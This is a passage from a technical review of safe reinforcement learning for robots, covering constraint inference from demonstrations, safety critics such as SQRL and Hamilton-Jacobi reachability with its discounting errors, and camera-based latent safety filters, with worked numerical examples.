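Assumptions about the shape of the constraint can also help. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) proves that a developer can recover straight-line limits exactly if they know how many there are and when the demonstrator was touching each one. On a floor plan, for example, two distinct points of contact are enough to draw the line. But Papadimitriou and Li call these assumptions strong, and a developer rarely knows this much about a boundary they still have to learn.

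### Detours for other reasons

ICRL treats a detour that the reward can't explain as evidence of danger. Suppose the short path is safe but cobbled, and the demonstrators dislike the cobbles so much that its true reward is −8. The long path then has a probability of 0.88 without any constraint, so ten long runs are unremarkable, with a likelihood of 0.28. A developer who left the cobbles out of the reward would still calculate a likelihood of 6 in ten billion and conclude that the short path must be forbidden.

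The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the short path contains a stairwell and the developer wrongly sets its reward at −8, forbidding the stairwell raises the likelihood only from 0.28 to 1. The penalty on the size of the constraint can outweigh this small gain, and the algorithm then does not forbid the stairwell.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the scale of the reward, which represents how consistently people choose the better path. With a reward of −0.1 per step instead of −1, the same ten long runs have a likelihood of about 1 in 3,000 without a constraint, so they are far weaker evidence for one.

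A single mistaken demonstration can rule out a correct constraint. If an eleventh run takes the short path by mistake, every constraint that forbids that path has a likelihood of 0. Allowing feasibility values between 0 and 1 avoids this. With ten long runs and one short one, the best-fitting feasibility for the short path is about 0.014, so the mistake weakens the constraint without removing it.

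### A new task or a different vehicle

A constraint carries over to a new reward better than a penalty does. In the two-path example, a penalty of 2.1 on the short path would also explain the demonstrations, because it lowers that path's total to −6.1, just below the long path's −6. But if roadworks then lengthen the long path to 8 steps, the short path is better again and the robot goes through the stairwell, whereas a prohibition would still keep it out. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to argue for learning constraints instead of adjusting the reward.

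But demonstrations reveal only the dangers that the demonstrators gave up reward to avoid. Suppose there is also a 10-step path that passes through a second stairwell at cell D. Once the short path is forbidden, the likelihood of the ten demonstrations is already 0.83, and forbidding D as well would barely raise it. If the quickest route for a later task goes through D, the learned constraint won't stop the robot from taking it.

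Changing the vehicle raises another difficulty. The expert driver in the braking example never hits the wall, so never comes within 10 m of it at 10 m/s. The recordings look the same whether the driver is avoiding only the wall or every state from which hitting it is inevitable. Control theorists call this larger set of states the backward reachable tube. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that ICRL recovers the tube rather than the failure set if the algorithm solves its problem exactly and the demonstrators visit every safe state at least occasionally.

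This is convenient for learning a safety boundary, because the edge of the larger set is the boundary for the demonstrator's vehicle. However, the boundary changes with the vehicle's brakes. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 5 m to stop, but the inherited constraint would keep it 10 m away. A car with brakes half as strong needs 20 m, so a filter that intervened only at the inherited boundary would act 10 m too late. Further training can correct the second problem, since a policy trained on the weaker car can learn to brake early enough to stay out of the forbidden region.

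Qadri and colleagues tested their main claim on two versions of a simulated car with a circular obstacle. One version could steer and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. ICRL used about 200 demonstrations by trained policies to infer a region resembling the backward reachable tube, which they had computed separately. The inferred region was larger for the less agile car. They attributed the remaining errors to places that few demonstrations covered. Adding tasks took a lot of computation because the loop has to train a policy for each one.

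Their conclusions about moving a constraint to another vehicle rest on a mathematical argument, since the simulation compares only the inferred and computed regions. As a remedy, they suggest that future work collect demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and forbid only the states that every inferred constraint forbids. The result should be closer to the failure set, which a developer could use to work out a new boundary for each vehicle.

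### Measuring the doubt

Inferring a single constraint doesn't show how many others would also fit the demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) estimates a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible feasibility value given the demonstrations. The spread of this distribution distinguishes an action with mixed evidence from one that no demonstrator came near, even when both have an average feasibility of 0.5.

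Their benchmark includes simulated robots that have to stay on one side of a line and a driving simulation, based on recorded motorway traffic, with limits on speed and distance. In some of the easier tasks, ICRL methods outperformed the algorithm that had trained the expert agents with the true constraint. This result is encouraging for ICRL in general, but it doesn't show how much the posterior helped. Another limitation is that the experts were trained agents, so their reward was known exactly, which is seldom true of people.

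Subramanian, Liu and colleagues argue in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a posterior average doesn't show how much a user should trust it. In their method, the user chooses a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and the method uses a feasibility value that the true feasibility should exceed with that probability. To find this value, a neural network compares a proposed run with each demonstration and adds up the evidence that the run is acceptable or unacceptable. The table below assumes a uniform prior and only favourable evidence.

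| Favourable evidence, in demonstrations | Average feasibility | Feasibility at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The method sets a tight constraint when it has few demonstrations and loosens it as evidence accumulates. If the policy can't reach the reward the user wants under the tight constraint, the method reports that it needs more demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues aim for a constraint at least as strict as the true one at the chosen confidence, but achieving this depends on a correct reward and on the network counting evidence accurately. More demonstrations of the long path can't show whether A or C is safe.

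Avoiding every potentially unsafe step can mean giving up reward. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a less cautious algorithm, SafeQIL, which combines expected reward and an assessment of safety in one score. SafeQIL can accept potentially unsafe steps if the path's expected reward is high enough. The paper reports advantages over earlier ICRL algorithms on benchmark tasks. For irreversible harms, however, this trade-off defeats much of the purpose of having a separate boundary.

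Some of the uncertainty comes from the environment, because an algorithm can't recognise a detour until it has learned where the other paths lead. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) bounds the error in the inferred cost by the sum of two terms. One depends on how well the algorithm has learned the effects of actions, and the other mainly on how well it has estimated the expert's policy. Of the paper's two exploration methods, BEAR chooses actions that should reduce this bound fastest, while PCSE explores only with policies from a set that should contain the best one.

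Yue and colleagues try to recover every minimal constraint that fits, instead of choosing one. In their tests, the exploration strategy PCSE significantly outperformed others and also worked in continuous environments, although most of their theory covers only finite numbers of states and actions. Exploration is itself risky, since a robot that investigates the short path may fall down the stairwell, so this approach is much easier to justify in a simulator.

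### Constraints for text

Rules such as "do not reveal private data" are easier to express in words than in coordinates. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning such rules from positive and negative demonstrations. A positive demonstration might be a correct and polite answer, and a negative one might be an answer that insults the user. The framework learns a reward and a set of costs from these examples, then trains a policy constrained by the costs.

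The experiment is much smaller than this ambition. An agent moves through a 5 × 5 grid of rooms, reads descriptions such as "You are in room (2, 3)", and chooses one of four directions. Chua and colleagues fixed the reward in advance. The main version learned a table of 100 numbers, the estimated probability of a violation for each move in each room, rather than a rule in words. Partway through training, the researchers added a second dangerous room. They ran ten trials of each method, including versions based on DistilBERT, a small language model.

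| Agent and constraint | Safe success, before / after the change | Violations per run, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Table, no constraint | 0.16 / 0.19 | 1.76 / 2.59 |
| Table, learned constraint | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 1.52 |
| Table, hand-coded constraint | 0.21 / 0.21 | 1.10 / 1.86 |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 0.30 / 0.29 | 1.34 / 2.18 |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0 / 0 |
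| DistilBERT, hand-coded constraint | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.08 / 0.04 |

The learned table roughly halved violations before the change and reduced them by about 40 per cent afterwards. Both differences are about 2.4 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent received new demonstrations that took the second dangerous room into account. The result therefore shows that the agent can relearn a constraint from fresh examples, but it provides little evidence on whether an old constraint generalises to a new danger.

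With DistilBERT, the agent committed no violations, which Chua and colleagues present as a success, but it reached the goal safely only 20 per cent of the time. An agent can avoid violations simply by staying in a corner. The standard deviation across trials was 0.40, as it would be if two of the ten trained agents always succeeded and the other eight never did. With the hand-coded constraint, the same model succeeded 90 per cent of the time with very few violations, so it was capable of the task.

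The negative demonstrations also only partly identify which moves are unsafe, because the training target is 1 for every move in a negative run, including the harmless moves before the agent reached danger. As with labels for whole episodes, these errors average out only if positive runs contain the same harmless moves.

### Cups, ropes and hammers

The tests described so far all ran in simulation. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports trials on real robots with constraints learned from video. The method uses inverse optimal control, which is closely related to ICRL but solves equations for the constraint instead of repeatedly retraining a policy. The equations use the fact that if a path is the best available, a constraint must block every small change that would improve it. If a demonstrator's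 hand curves when a straight movement would be more efficient, the method attributes the curve to a constraint.

A depth camera records the demonstration, and software tracks a few points on each object. A neural network learns how those points move. The method assumes the demonstrator wanted to move the points as little as possible, and solves for the minimum distances and tilt limits that would make the recorded path close to optimal. A planner uses these limits, with an extra margin for prediction errors, to find a path from a new starting position.

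| Task on a real robot | Trials | Error in the learned clearance |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot drives round an obstacle | 5 | 2.1 cm |
| Arm carries a cup past an obstacle without tilting it too far | 5 | 4.5 cm |
| Two arms pull a rope round an obstacle | 6 | 2.9 cm |
| Arm lifts a cup, pours and puts it down | 5 | 2.0 cm |
| Arm turns a hammer and places it on a shelf | 5 | 0.4 cm |

The robots satisfied the learned constraints and reached their goals in all 26 trials, so the method can work outside a simulator. However, five trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. In 100 simulated rope trials, 8 per cent of the plans failed the obstacle check.

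Qiu and colleagues compared their method with others only in simulation. On the driving task, it avoided the obstacle in all 1,000 trials, while a method that learned a cost but no firm constraint avoided it in only 7 per cent. This is good evidence for learning an explicit constraint. The comparison with K-VIL, a method that imitates the movement of tracked points, is less decisive. K-VIL kept the clearance inferred from the demonstrations in only 18 per cent of trials, but it avoided the obstacle in 99.7 per cent. Because it usually passed closer than the demonstrators did without hitting anything, part of the inferred boundary reflects the distance the demonstrators preferred rather than the distance needed to avoid a collision.

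Qiu and colleagues also tested the algorithm when the demonstrator's objective was uncertain. They gave it three candidate objectives for the driving task and let it learn their weights together with the constraint. The clearance error rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 cm. However, the correct objective was one of the three, so the test doesn't cover a demonstrator who avoids cobbles for a reason the developer never considered. Tracking errors had a larger effect. Adding random noise of 5 cm to each coordinate of the tracked points raised the clearance error to 7.4 cm.

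The method partly avoids the ambiguity of the two-path example because its designers chose the possible kinds of constraint in advance. For an obstacle, the camera has already located the centre, so the algorithm only has to find a radius. This works well for keeping a cup upright or a rope clear of a post, but distances and angles alone can't express a rule about handing knives to children.

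## Training a safety critic

The signals covered so far mark danger at one moment or in a whole run. A safety critic passes the signal back to earlier steps, so a step towards a crash gets a bad score well before the impact.

Most safety critics learn to predict either the chance that the system will fail later or the smallest safety margin it will reach. Both quantities are defined recursively, with each state's score depending on the score of the next state, so a state that leads to a badly scored state should also score badly. This allows the critic to learn from single steps.

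### The chance of failing later

Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. Its only signal is the binary failure label, written I(s) for a state s. The score of taking action a in state s is:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is the discount factor. If the robot has already failed, the score is 1. Otherwise it is γ times the expected score one step later. Suppose γ is 0.7 and stepping onto a wet tile makes the robot fall 10 per cent of the time, with no further danger if it stays upright. The step scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and an action that always leads to it scores 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.049.

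This recursion comes from the sum of all future failure labels, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. Failure ends the run, so at most one label can be 1, and the sum averaged over many runs is the probability of failure, with later failures counting for less. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate sums of this kind, so SQRL can use them with the failure label in place of the reward.

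### The smallest margin ahead

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory named after a differential equation, uses the size of the safety margin as well as its sign. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from state s if its controller does everything right, the number that was −2 for the car 8 m from the wall. Along any path, the smallest margin is either the current one or the smallest of those still to come. This gives the recursion:

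V(s) = min( margin(s), best next V )

The best next V is the highest value that any available action leads to. A value of zero or more means the system can stay out of the failure set permanently.

The Hamilton-Jacobi recursion replaces the addition in ordinary reinforcement learning with a minimum, because a sum of margins can rank a crash above a safe path. A program that maximised the sum would choose a path with margins 4, 4 and −1, which ends in a crash, over a safe path with margins 1, 1 and 1, because the sums are 7 and 3. Penalising only negative margins would correct that choice, but every safe path would then have a penalty of zero, however close it came to a crash. Ten steps at −0.1 would also receive the same total penalty as one step at −1.

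### Why learning needs a discount

The recursion above is unsuitable for learning because it can have more than one solution. If a car is parked 5 m from the wall and never moves, its next state is the same as its current one, so the recursion becomes V = min(5, V). The correct value is 5, but every lower number also satisfies the equation. If the critic's initial estimate for this state were −100, training would never correct it.

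In 2019, Jaime Fisac and colleagues added a discount to solve this problem. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the undiscounted recursion is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not bring two different estimates closer together. The discounted version is:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · margin(s) + γ · min( margin(s), best next V )

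The parked car's only possible value is now 5. We can interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run stops immediately and the car keeps its current margin.

In the appendix on ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi give a short proof that this version converges. Updating any two estimates of the value function adds the same term, (1 − γ) · margin(s), to both, so it cancels in their difference. Taking a minimum with the same margin, or choosing the best action, can't increase the largest difference between the estimates, and the factor γ shrinks it. With repeated updates, every starting estimate therefore converges to the same value function.

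The error shrinks faster when γ is lower. Reducing the largest error to 1 per cent of its starting size takes at most 44 rounds of updates to every state at γ = 0.9, and at most 459 rounds at γ = 0.99.

The proof assumes a table with an exact entry for every state. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that it doesn't fully carry over to a neural network trained on limited data, so they describe their safety claims as empirical. However, the discounted recursion can handle larger systems than exact computation can. Ganai and colleagues list results from the 2019 method on systems with up to 18 state variables, three times the practical limit for exact computation, though only for systems without random disturbances.

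### What the discount hides

The discount also changes the answer. Suppose a robot can follow only one path, along which its margins are 5, 3, 1 and −1. It can't avoid the failure at the end, so every state on the path is doomed and has a true value of −1. Working backwards with γ = 0.9 gives:

- Fourth state: −1
- Third state: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.80
- Second state: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.80) = −0.42
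- First state: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−0.42) = +0.12

The first state has a positive value, +0.12, so the critic classifies it as safe, which is a false-safe error. Training did not cause this error, and more data would not fix it, because +0.12 is the exact solution of the discounted recursion. The value on this path is a weighted average of the four margins, and the large margins at the start outweigh the failure at the end.

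| State | Margin | True value | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −1 | +0.12 | −0.88 |
| Second | 3 | −1 | −0.42 | −0.94 |
| Third | 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| Fourth | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At γ = 0.99, all four values have the correct sign. The first state's value changes sign at a γ of about 0.91, but with a larger first margin or a longer path, even 0.99 can be too low. Discounting can only raise the value, because it mixes in some of the current margin, which is never smaller than the worst margin to come. In a deterministic system, an exact solution can therefore misclassify a doomed state as safe, but not the reverse.

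The size of the failure margin also affects where the boundary falls, even with the same robot and discount. In the comparison of signals on ShieldVLA, the binary signal was +1 while the robot was safe and −5 on collision. The value of a state from which a crash is certain in k steps is then 1 − 6γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this becomes positive when the crash is 179 steps away. If a collision counted as −1 instead, the value would become positive at 69 steps.

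The critic's time horizon in seconds depends on γ and the length of a time step. If γ is the probability of continuing after each step, a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Tayal and Nambi use a γ of 0.95 for the TurtleBot, which acts every 0.1 seconds, and 0.99 for the Franka arm, which acts every 0.02 seconds, so both horizons are about 2 seconds. If a developer makes a robot act twice as often without changing γ, the horizon halves.

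SQRL has the same problem in a different form. A failure that is certain to happen in k steps scores γᵏ. At γ = 0.7, a certain failure five steps ahead scores 0.7⁵ = 0.17, which is low enough to pass a threshold of 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues set a stricter default threshold of 0.1, and used γ = 0.65 with two thresholds in their navigation test.

| γ | Highest score allowed | Certain failure passes if it is at least this far ahead |
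|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 (illustration) | 5 steps |
| 0.7 | 0.1 (SQRL default) | 7 steps |
| 0.65 | 0.2 (navigation test) | 4 steps |
| 0.65 | 0.05 (navigation test) | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.1 (illustration) | 230 steps |

How early a safety critic needs to warn of a failure depends on how quickly the system can recover. A six-step warning is enough for a walking robot that can always regain its balance within six steps, but too late for a lorry that needs a hundred steps to stop. The choice of discount therefore assumes a recovery time, which a developer can compare with the longest recovery the system is likely to need.

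### New recursions from 2026

Raising γ towards 1 reduces the error but slows learning. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead change where the discount acts. They write their theory for a system that tries to reach a target and note that the case of avoiding failure is analogous. For avoiding failure in discrete steps, the recursion amounts to:

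V(s) = min( margin(s), γ · best next V )

The discount now shrinks future margins without mixing in the present one. Multiplying a margin by γ can't change its sign, so a negative future margin stays negative when discounted back to the current state. On the four-state path with γ = 0.9, the values are −0.73, −0.81, −0.90 and −1, so every doomed state has the correct sign.

El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their recursion is a contraction with exactly one solution, and that this solution equals the value function of a discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation that preserves the true boundary. The theory assumes a deterministic system with smooth dynamics and bounded margins. In numerical experiments, the results closely matched Hamilton-Jacobi solutions and placed the zero line in the same position. This comparison is possible only for systems small enough to solve by conventional means, so it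 doesn't show how well the recursion works for a robot with a camera.

Discounting that keeps the margin's sign can make safe and doomed states hard to tell apart when there is no time limit. The car parked 5 m from the wall always has a margin of 5, but its discounted margin after t steps is 5γᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. Its value, the smallest discounted margin, is therefore 0, as it is for every state from which the system can stay safe permanently. Doomed states have negative values, but a failure 50 steps ahead with a margin of −1 has a value of only −0.005 at γ = 0.9. A neural network would have to distinguish −0.005 from 0, and a developer who required a value slightly above zero as a precaution would reject every state.

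El-Hajj and colleagues also prove their results for a fixed time limit, which eases this difficulty. With a limit of 20 steps, the parked car has a value of 0.61, but a positive value then means only that the system can stay safe for 20 steps. The new recursion puts the boundary in the right place in theory, but the values on either side of it differ very little, which gives a critic little to learn from.

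Rao and colleagues address a different problem, the conflict between safety and the task. They learn a joint value that combines the two. Leaving out the disturbances that their full version allows for, the recursion is:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · min( r, margin(s) ) + γ · min( r + best next Q, safety value )

Here r is the task reward, and the safety value comes from a critic trained at the same time using the discounted recursion from 2019. The second minimum caps a plan's value at its safety value, however large the expected reward, so the policy gains nothing by pursuing reward through dangerous states. This requires the developer to put margins and rewards on comparable scales. If rewards add up to 50 and the safety value never exceeds 3, the cap applies almost everywhere and hides the differences between good and bad ways of doing the task.

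Rao and colleagues prove that the joint recursion is a contraction when the safety values are fixed, and that the safety recursion is a contraction when the policy is fixed. In practice both change together, and a tiny change in the joint value can switch the best action and abruptly change the safety value. They therefore update the safety critic quickly and the joint value slowly, and prove that this converges to a set of limiting solutions for systems with finitely many states. In experiments with neural networks on simulated control tasks from the standard Gymnasium and SafetyGymnasium test collections, there were almost no safety violations after training, even with adversarial disturbances.

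That result is encouraging for combining safety with the task, but the discount remains a problem. The critic still uses the 2019 recursion, and Rao and colleagues equate the region where its value is positive with the safe set only as γ approaches 1. On the four-state path at γ = 0.9, the critic would give the first state a value of +0.12.

### Whose future the critic predicts

The Hamilton-Jacobi recursion assumes that the best possible controller takes over after each action, while SQRL assumes that a particular policy does. The choice of policy can determine where the safety boundary lies.

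On a narrow bridge that takes five steps to cross, a beginner might have a 20 per cent chance of falling at each step, and a practised robot a 1 per cent chance. At γ = 0.7, the risk score for setting out is 0.30 for the beginner and 0.02 for the practised robot. With a threshold of 0.1, a critic trained on the beginner's data would stop even the practised robot from crossing. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic can be pessimistic in this way, giving a cautious action a bad score because reckless ones followed it in the data.

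SQRL trains the critic on a constrained policy, which takes only actions that the critic rates as safe enough. The critic and the policy each depend on the other, so SQRL improves them together. As the critic becomes more accurate, the constrained policy avoids more of the real dangers, and the risk scores of harmless actions fall.

The implementation departs from this plan. At the start of training, the critic predicts that most actions will fail, so the constraint would rule out nearly all of them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore draw the next action a′ in the training target from the unconstrained policy, although they collect the data with the constrained one. Strictly, this target describes what happens if the constraint is absent from the next step onwards. The resulting scores should, if anything, overstate the risk to the constrained policy, which is less dangerous than understating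 it. However, the critic used in the experiments differs slightly from the one in the safety proof.

ShieldVLA's theory and practice differ in a similar way. Tayal and Nambi interpret a negative score as proof that every later policy would end in a violation. This interpretation requires the critic's training target to use the best next action. Only the critics for the two Safety-CHORES tasks do this, by picking the highest-scoring of 20 possible actions. The target uses the current policy's average action for Dubins-VL and the TurtleBot, and an action sampled from the current policy for the Franka arm, so those critics estimate whether the current policy will stay safe. Rao and colleagues point out that the safe set of any one policy lies inside the largest possible safe set, so a negative score may only mean that the robot hasn't yet learned how to avoid the violation.

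Picking the action with the highest score can make a state look safer than it is, because a critic's scores contain errors and the highest score is often the one with the largest upward error. Suppose that all 20 actions have a true value of −0.1, and that the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 scores will then average about +0.09, so the state will usually look safe even though none of the actions are. On the Franka arm, Tayal and Nambi train two critics and build the target from the lower of the two scores. They found that this mattered most on the arm, where the policy chooses its actions partly at random.

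### Near misses and rare failures

To learn where the boundary lies, a critic needs data from both sides of it. SQRL gathers this data during pre-training. The policy learns the easier practice task with soft actor-critic, which rewards varied behaviour as well as success, so the robot tries many different actions. At intervals, the constrained policy runs a few complete episodes, and the critic trains on these.

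During those episodes, SQRL looks for risky actions. It draws candidate actions from the policy, scores them with the current critic, and favours those just below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, an action scored 0.09 tests the boundary, while one scored 0.01 will probably turn out safe and provide little new information. If the robot falls more often than the score predicted, training moves the critic's boundary inwards. This method is acceptable only where falls are harmless, because it seeks out the actions where a mistake is most likely to matter.

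Pre-training took 50,000 steps in the navigation task, 500,000 for the four-legged robot and a million for the robot hand. The critic learns from a small store of recent episodes, separate from the larger store that trains the policy. Srinivasan and colleagues found that recent episodes gave better estimates of the failure probability, which makes sense because the critic is meant to evaluate the current policy. In a comparison on the four-legged robot, training the critic on fresh episodes also made falls during pre-training less frequent on average.

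Once a robot rarely crashes, its recent data contains few crashes, and a critic trained on that data may gradually become less accurate about them. Tayal and Nambi therefore train their critic from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that can be reused many times, while the policy learns only from new steps. The discounted recursion can use old steps because each one records the result of one action, regardless of which policy chose it.

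A replay buffer lets the critic reuse rare failures, but they remain rare in the batches it trains on. If one step in 1,000 is a failure, a random batch of 256 steps, the size used for ShieldVLA, contains no failure 77 per cent of the time. On the TurtleBot, the buffer also holds only 500,000 of the training run's 12 million steps, or about 4 per cent. If new steps replace the oldest ones, as is usual, the early policy's crashes disappear from the buffer long before training ends. A developer could keep failures in a separate buffer and include a fixed number in every batch, but the critic would then overestimate how often random accidents happen unless the training corrected for the extra copies.

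Recorded data can replace practice failures altogether. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a discounted critic on recordings of a real vehicle driven at its limits. A swerve that misses an obstacle can still make a car skid, so their margin combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability. It does this by smoothly approximating the greater of the two dangers, which slightly overstates the danger when both are near their limits.

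Jiang and colleagues then used the critic's output as a cost while training a driving policy. In simulation and in tests with a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, the policy reached its goal more often than the alternatives and kept larger safety margins. Recordings of extreme driving suit this purpose because they include many states near the boundary, which ordinary driving seldom reaches. But the data are fixed, so the critic must extrapolate to manoeuvres that no driver tried. Choosing the best next action makes this problem worse, because an overrated manoeuvre is not corrected if nobody tests it.

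### Setting the threshold

In theory, the Hamilton-Jacobi boundary is at zero, but a learned critic needs a buffer against its errors. ShieldVLA accepts an action only if its score exceeds a threshold δ, which ranges from 0.05 on the Safety-CHORES tasks to 0.2 on Dubins-VL. Tayal and Nambi tested several values of δ on Dubins-VL with the same critic.

| Threshold δ | Success rate | Cumulative cost |
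|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 4.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.05 removed about four-fifths of the cost without lowering the success rate. This would be expected if the critic gave many slightly unsafe actions scores just above zero, as discounting tends to do. The exact figures are less reliable. At a threshold of 0.2, the same test gave a success rate of 0.37, while the main results give 0.32. The main results also give a cost of 1.30 at that threshold, far above the 0.08 that the test found at a looser one.

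A threshold can compensate for the discount only if the error is small. On the four-state path, a threshold of 0.2 would correctly reject the first state, whose value is 0.12. If that state's margin were 10 instead of 5, its value would be 0.62 and it would pass, although the robot would still be unable to avoid failure. The threshold also has the same units as the margin, which may be metres for one signal and the output of a logistic curve for another, so a threshold that works on one robot is little guide to the right threshold for another.

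In SQRL, the threshold is an upper limit on the discounted chance of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues showed that it controls how much risk the agent takes, using a navigation task with a direct route between two lava pits and a longer route around them. The agent consistently took the direct route over several trials with a threshold of 0.2, even though random noise disturbed its movements, and consistently took the longer one with a threshold of 0.05. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold and the discount during pre-training, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe.

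The proof by Srinivasan and colleagues limits only the discounted probability of failure, so a threshold of 0.1 does not guarantee that the robot will fail at most 10 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen in seven steps has a discounted probability of 0.08, which is below the threshold. The proof also assumes that the critic is perfectly accurate and that every state short of failure has some action that can lead to another such state. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall violates the second assumption, because just before impact no action avoids a crash. For systems with momentum, the threshold is better understood as a setting to tune against measured failure rates.

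### The last step of a run

Anyone who implements ShieldVLA from its published description should check how the critic handles the end of a run. The recursion needs the value of the next state, but a run that has ended has no next state. Tayal and Nambi write the training target for an observation o as:

target = (1 − γ) · margin(o) + γ · (1 − done) · min( margin(o), next Q )

The flag "done" is 1 at the end of a run and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the formula's second term disappears and only (1 − γ) · margin(o) remains. This differs from the accompanying text, according to which a terminal state returns its immediate margin. At γ = 0.99, a collision with a margin of −1 gets a target of −0.01 rather than −1.

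The appendix does not correct this. Its convergence proof covers the recursion without the "done" flag, and its pseudocode refers back to the same equation. The published results don't show whether the code follows the formula or the text.

On the four-state path at γ = 0.99, the printed formula assigns values of about +0.08, +0.03 and +0.0001 to the three doomed states before the failure, so all three look safe. If the final state's target is its whole margin instead, the values are −0.88, −0.94 and −0.98. The printed formula also gives a robot arm that reaches its goal with a margin of 2 a target of only 0.02. This is below the Franka threshold of 0.08, so the critic would classify a successful finish as unsafe.

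Returning the whole margin of o may still not be enough. Many replay buffers store an observation together with the one that follows it, and set "done" when the following observation ends the run. In that case o is the moment before the crash, its margin may still be positive, and the margin of the crash itself never enters the target. The target for the final step should then use the margin of the last observation, o′, in place of the next score:

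target = (1 − γ) · margin(o) + γ · min( margin(o), margin(o′) )

Before training a large model, a developer can test for both mistakes by running the code on the four-state path with a simple table of values. At γ = 0.99, the first state's value should settle at −0.88.

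## Learning the boundary from camera images in a world model

The Hamilton-Jacobi recursion requires a margin for every state and a way to find out where each action leads. A developer has neither for the robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. The camera images don't show where the sweets lie inside the bag, and a developer who knew all their positions would still need a model of how the soft plastic, loose sweets, gripper and table push against one another.

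Distance can also be the wrong measure. In a simulated test by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot must lift a green block from a narrow gap between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither falls over, so a margin based on distance would rule out contact that the task requires. Their latent safety filter instead learns both the margin and the effects of actions from recordings.

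### From recordings to a filter

The developer first trains a world model on recorded camera images and robot actions. One network, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state. Another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. This training needs no safety labels. For the experiment with the bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues used 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag without spilling any Skittles, and 150 in which it spilled some.

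Next, a person marks the images that show a failure, and a small classifier learns to turn each latent state z into a score ℓ(z), positive for safe images and negative for failures. Its training loss is:

max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a safe image, and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for a failure

The constant δ stops the classifier from giving every image a score of zero. At δ = 1, a safe image with a score of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the loss, and one with a score of 1.2 adds nothing. The score then serves as the safety margin, although it is cruder than a distance. The loss is zero for any score that has the correct sign and is at least δ from zero, so a state with a score of 2 may be no further from a spill than one with a score of 1.

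The safety recursion then runs inside the world model. The training program encodes a recorded image, and the world model predicts what would follow from a series of actions. The critic learns from these predictions, called imagined futures, using the discounted recursion from 2019, while a fallback policy learns to choose the actions that the critic scores highest. In a test with a simulated car, each imagined future lasted at most 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from anything in the recordings.

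Once the robot is working, the filter predicts the next latent state for each action the task policy proposes and computes that state's value. If the value is above a threshold (0.3 on the real arm), the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action for that step. The arm repeats this check 15 times a second. Switching between policies can be abrupt, so *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) proposes smooth corrections instead.

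### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on the simulated car, because they could compute its true boundary. Using 2,000 drives with random steering, the filter learned to keep the car away from a round obstacle. It misclassified 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for a critic that received the car's exact position. But the image-based fallback policy avoided the obstacle slightly less often, succeeding from 240 of 250 starting states in which a perfect driver could stay safe, compared with 246 for the policy that used the exact position.

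In the block test, the critic detected danger at step 14 of a 28-step run, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier alone didn't react until step 28, when the blocks had fallen. Nakamura and colleagues also trained a critic with SQRL's recursion, using the same world model and classifier, and ran each version from 50 starting positions.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Unfinished |
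|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
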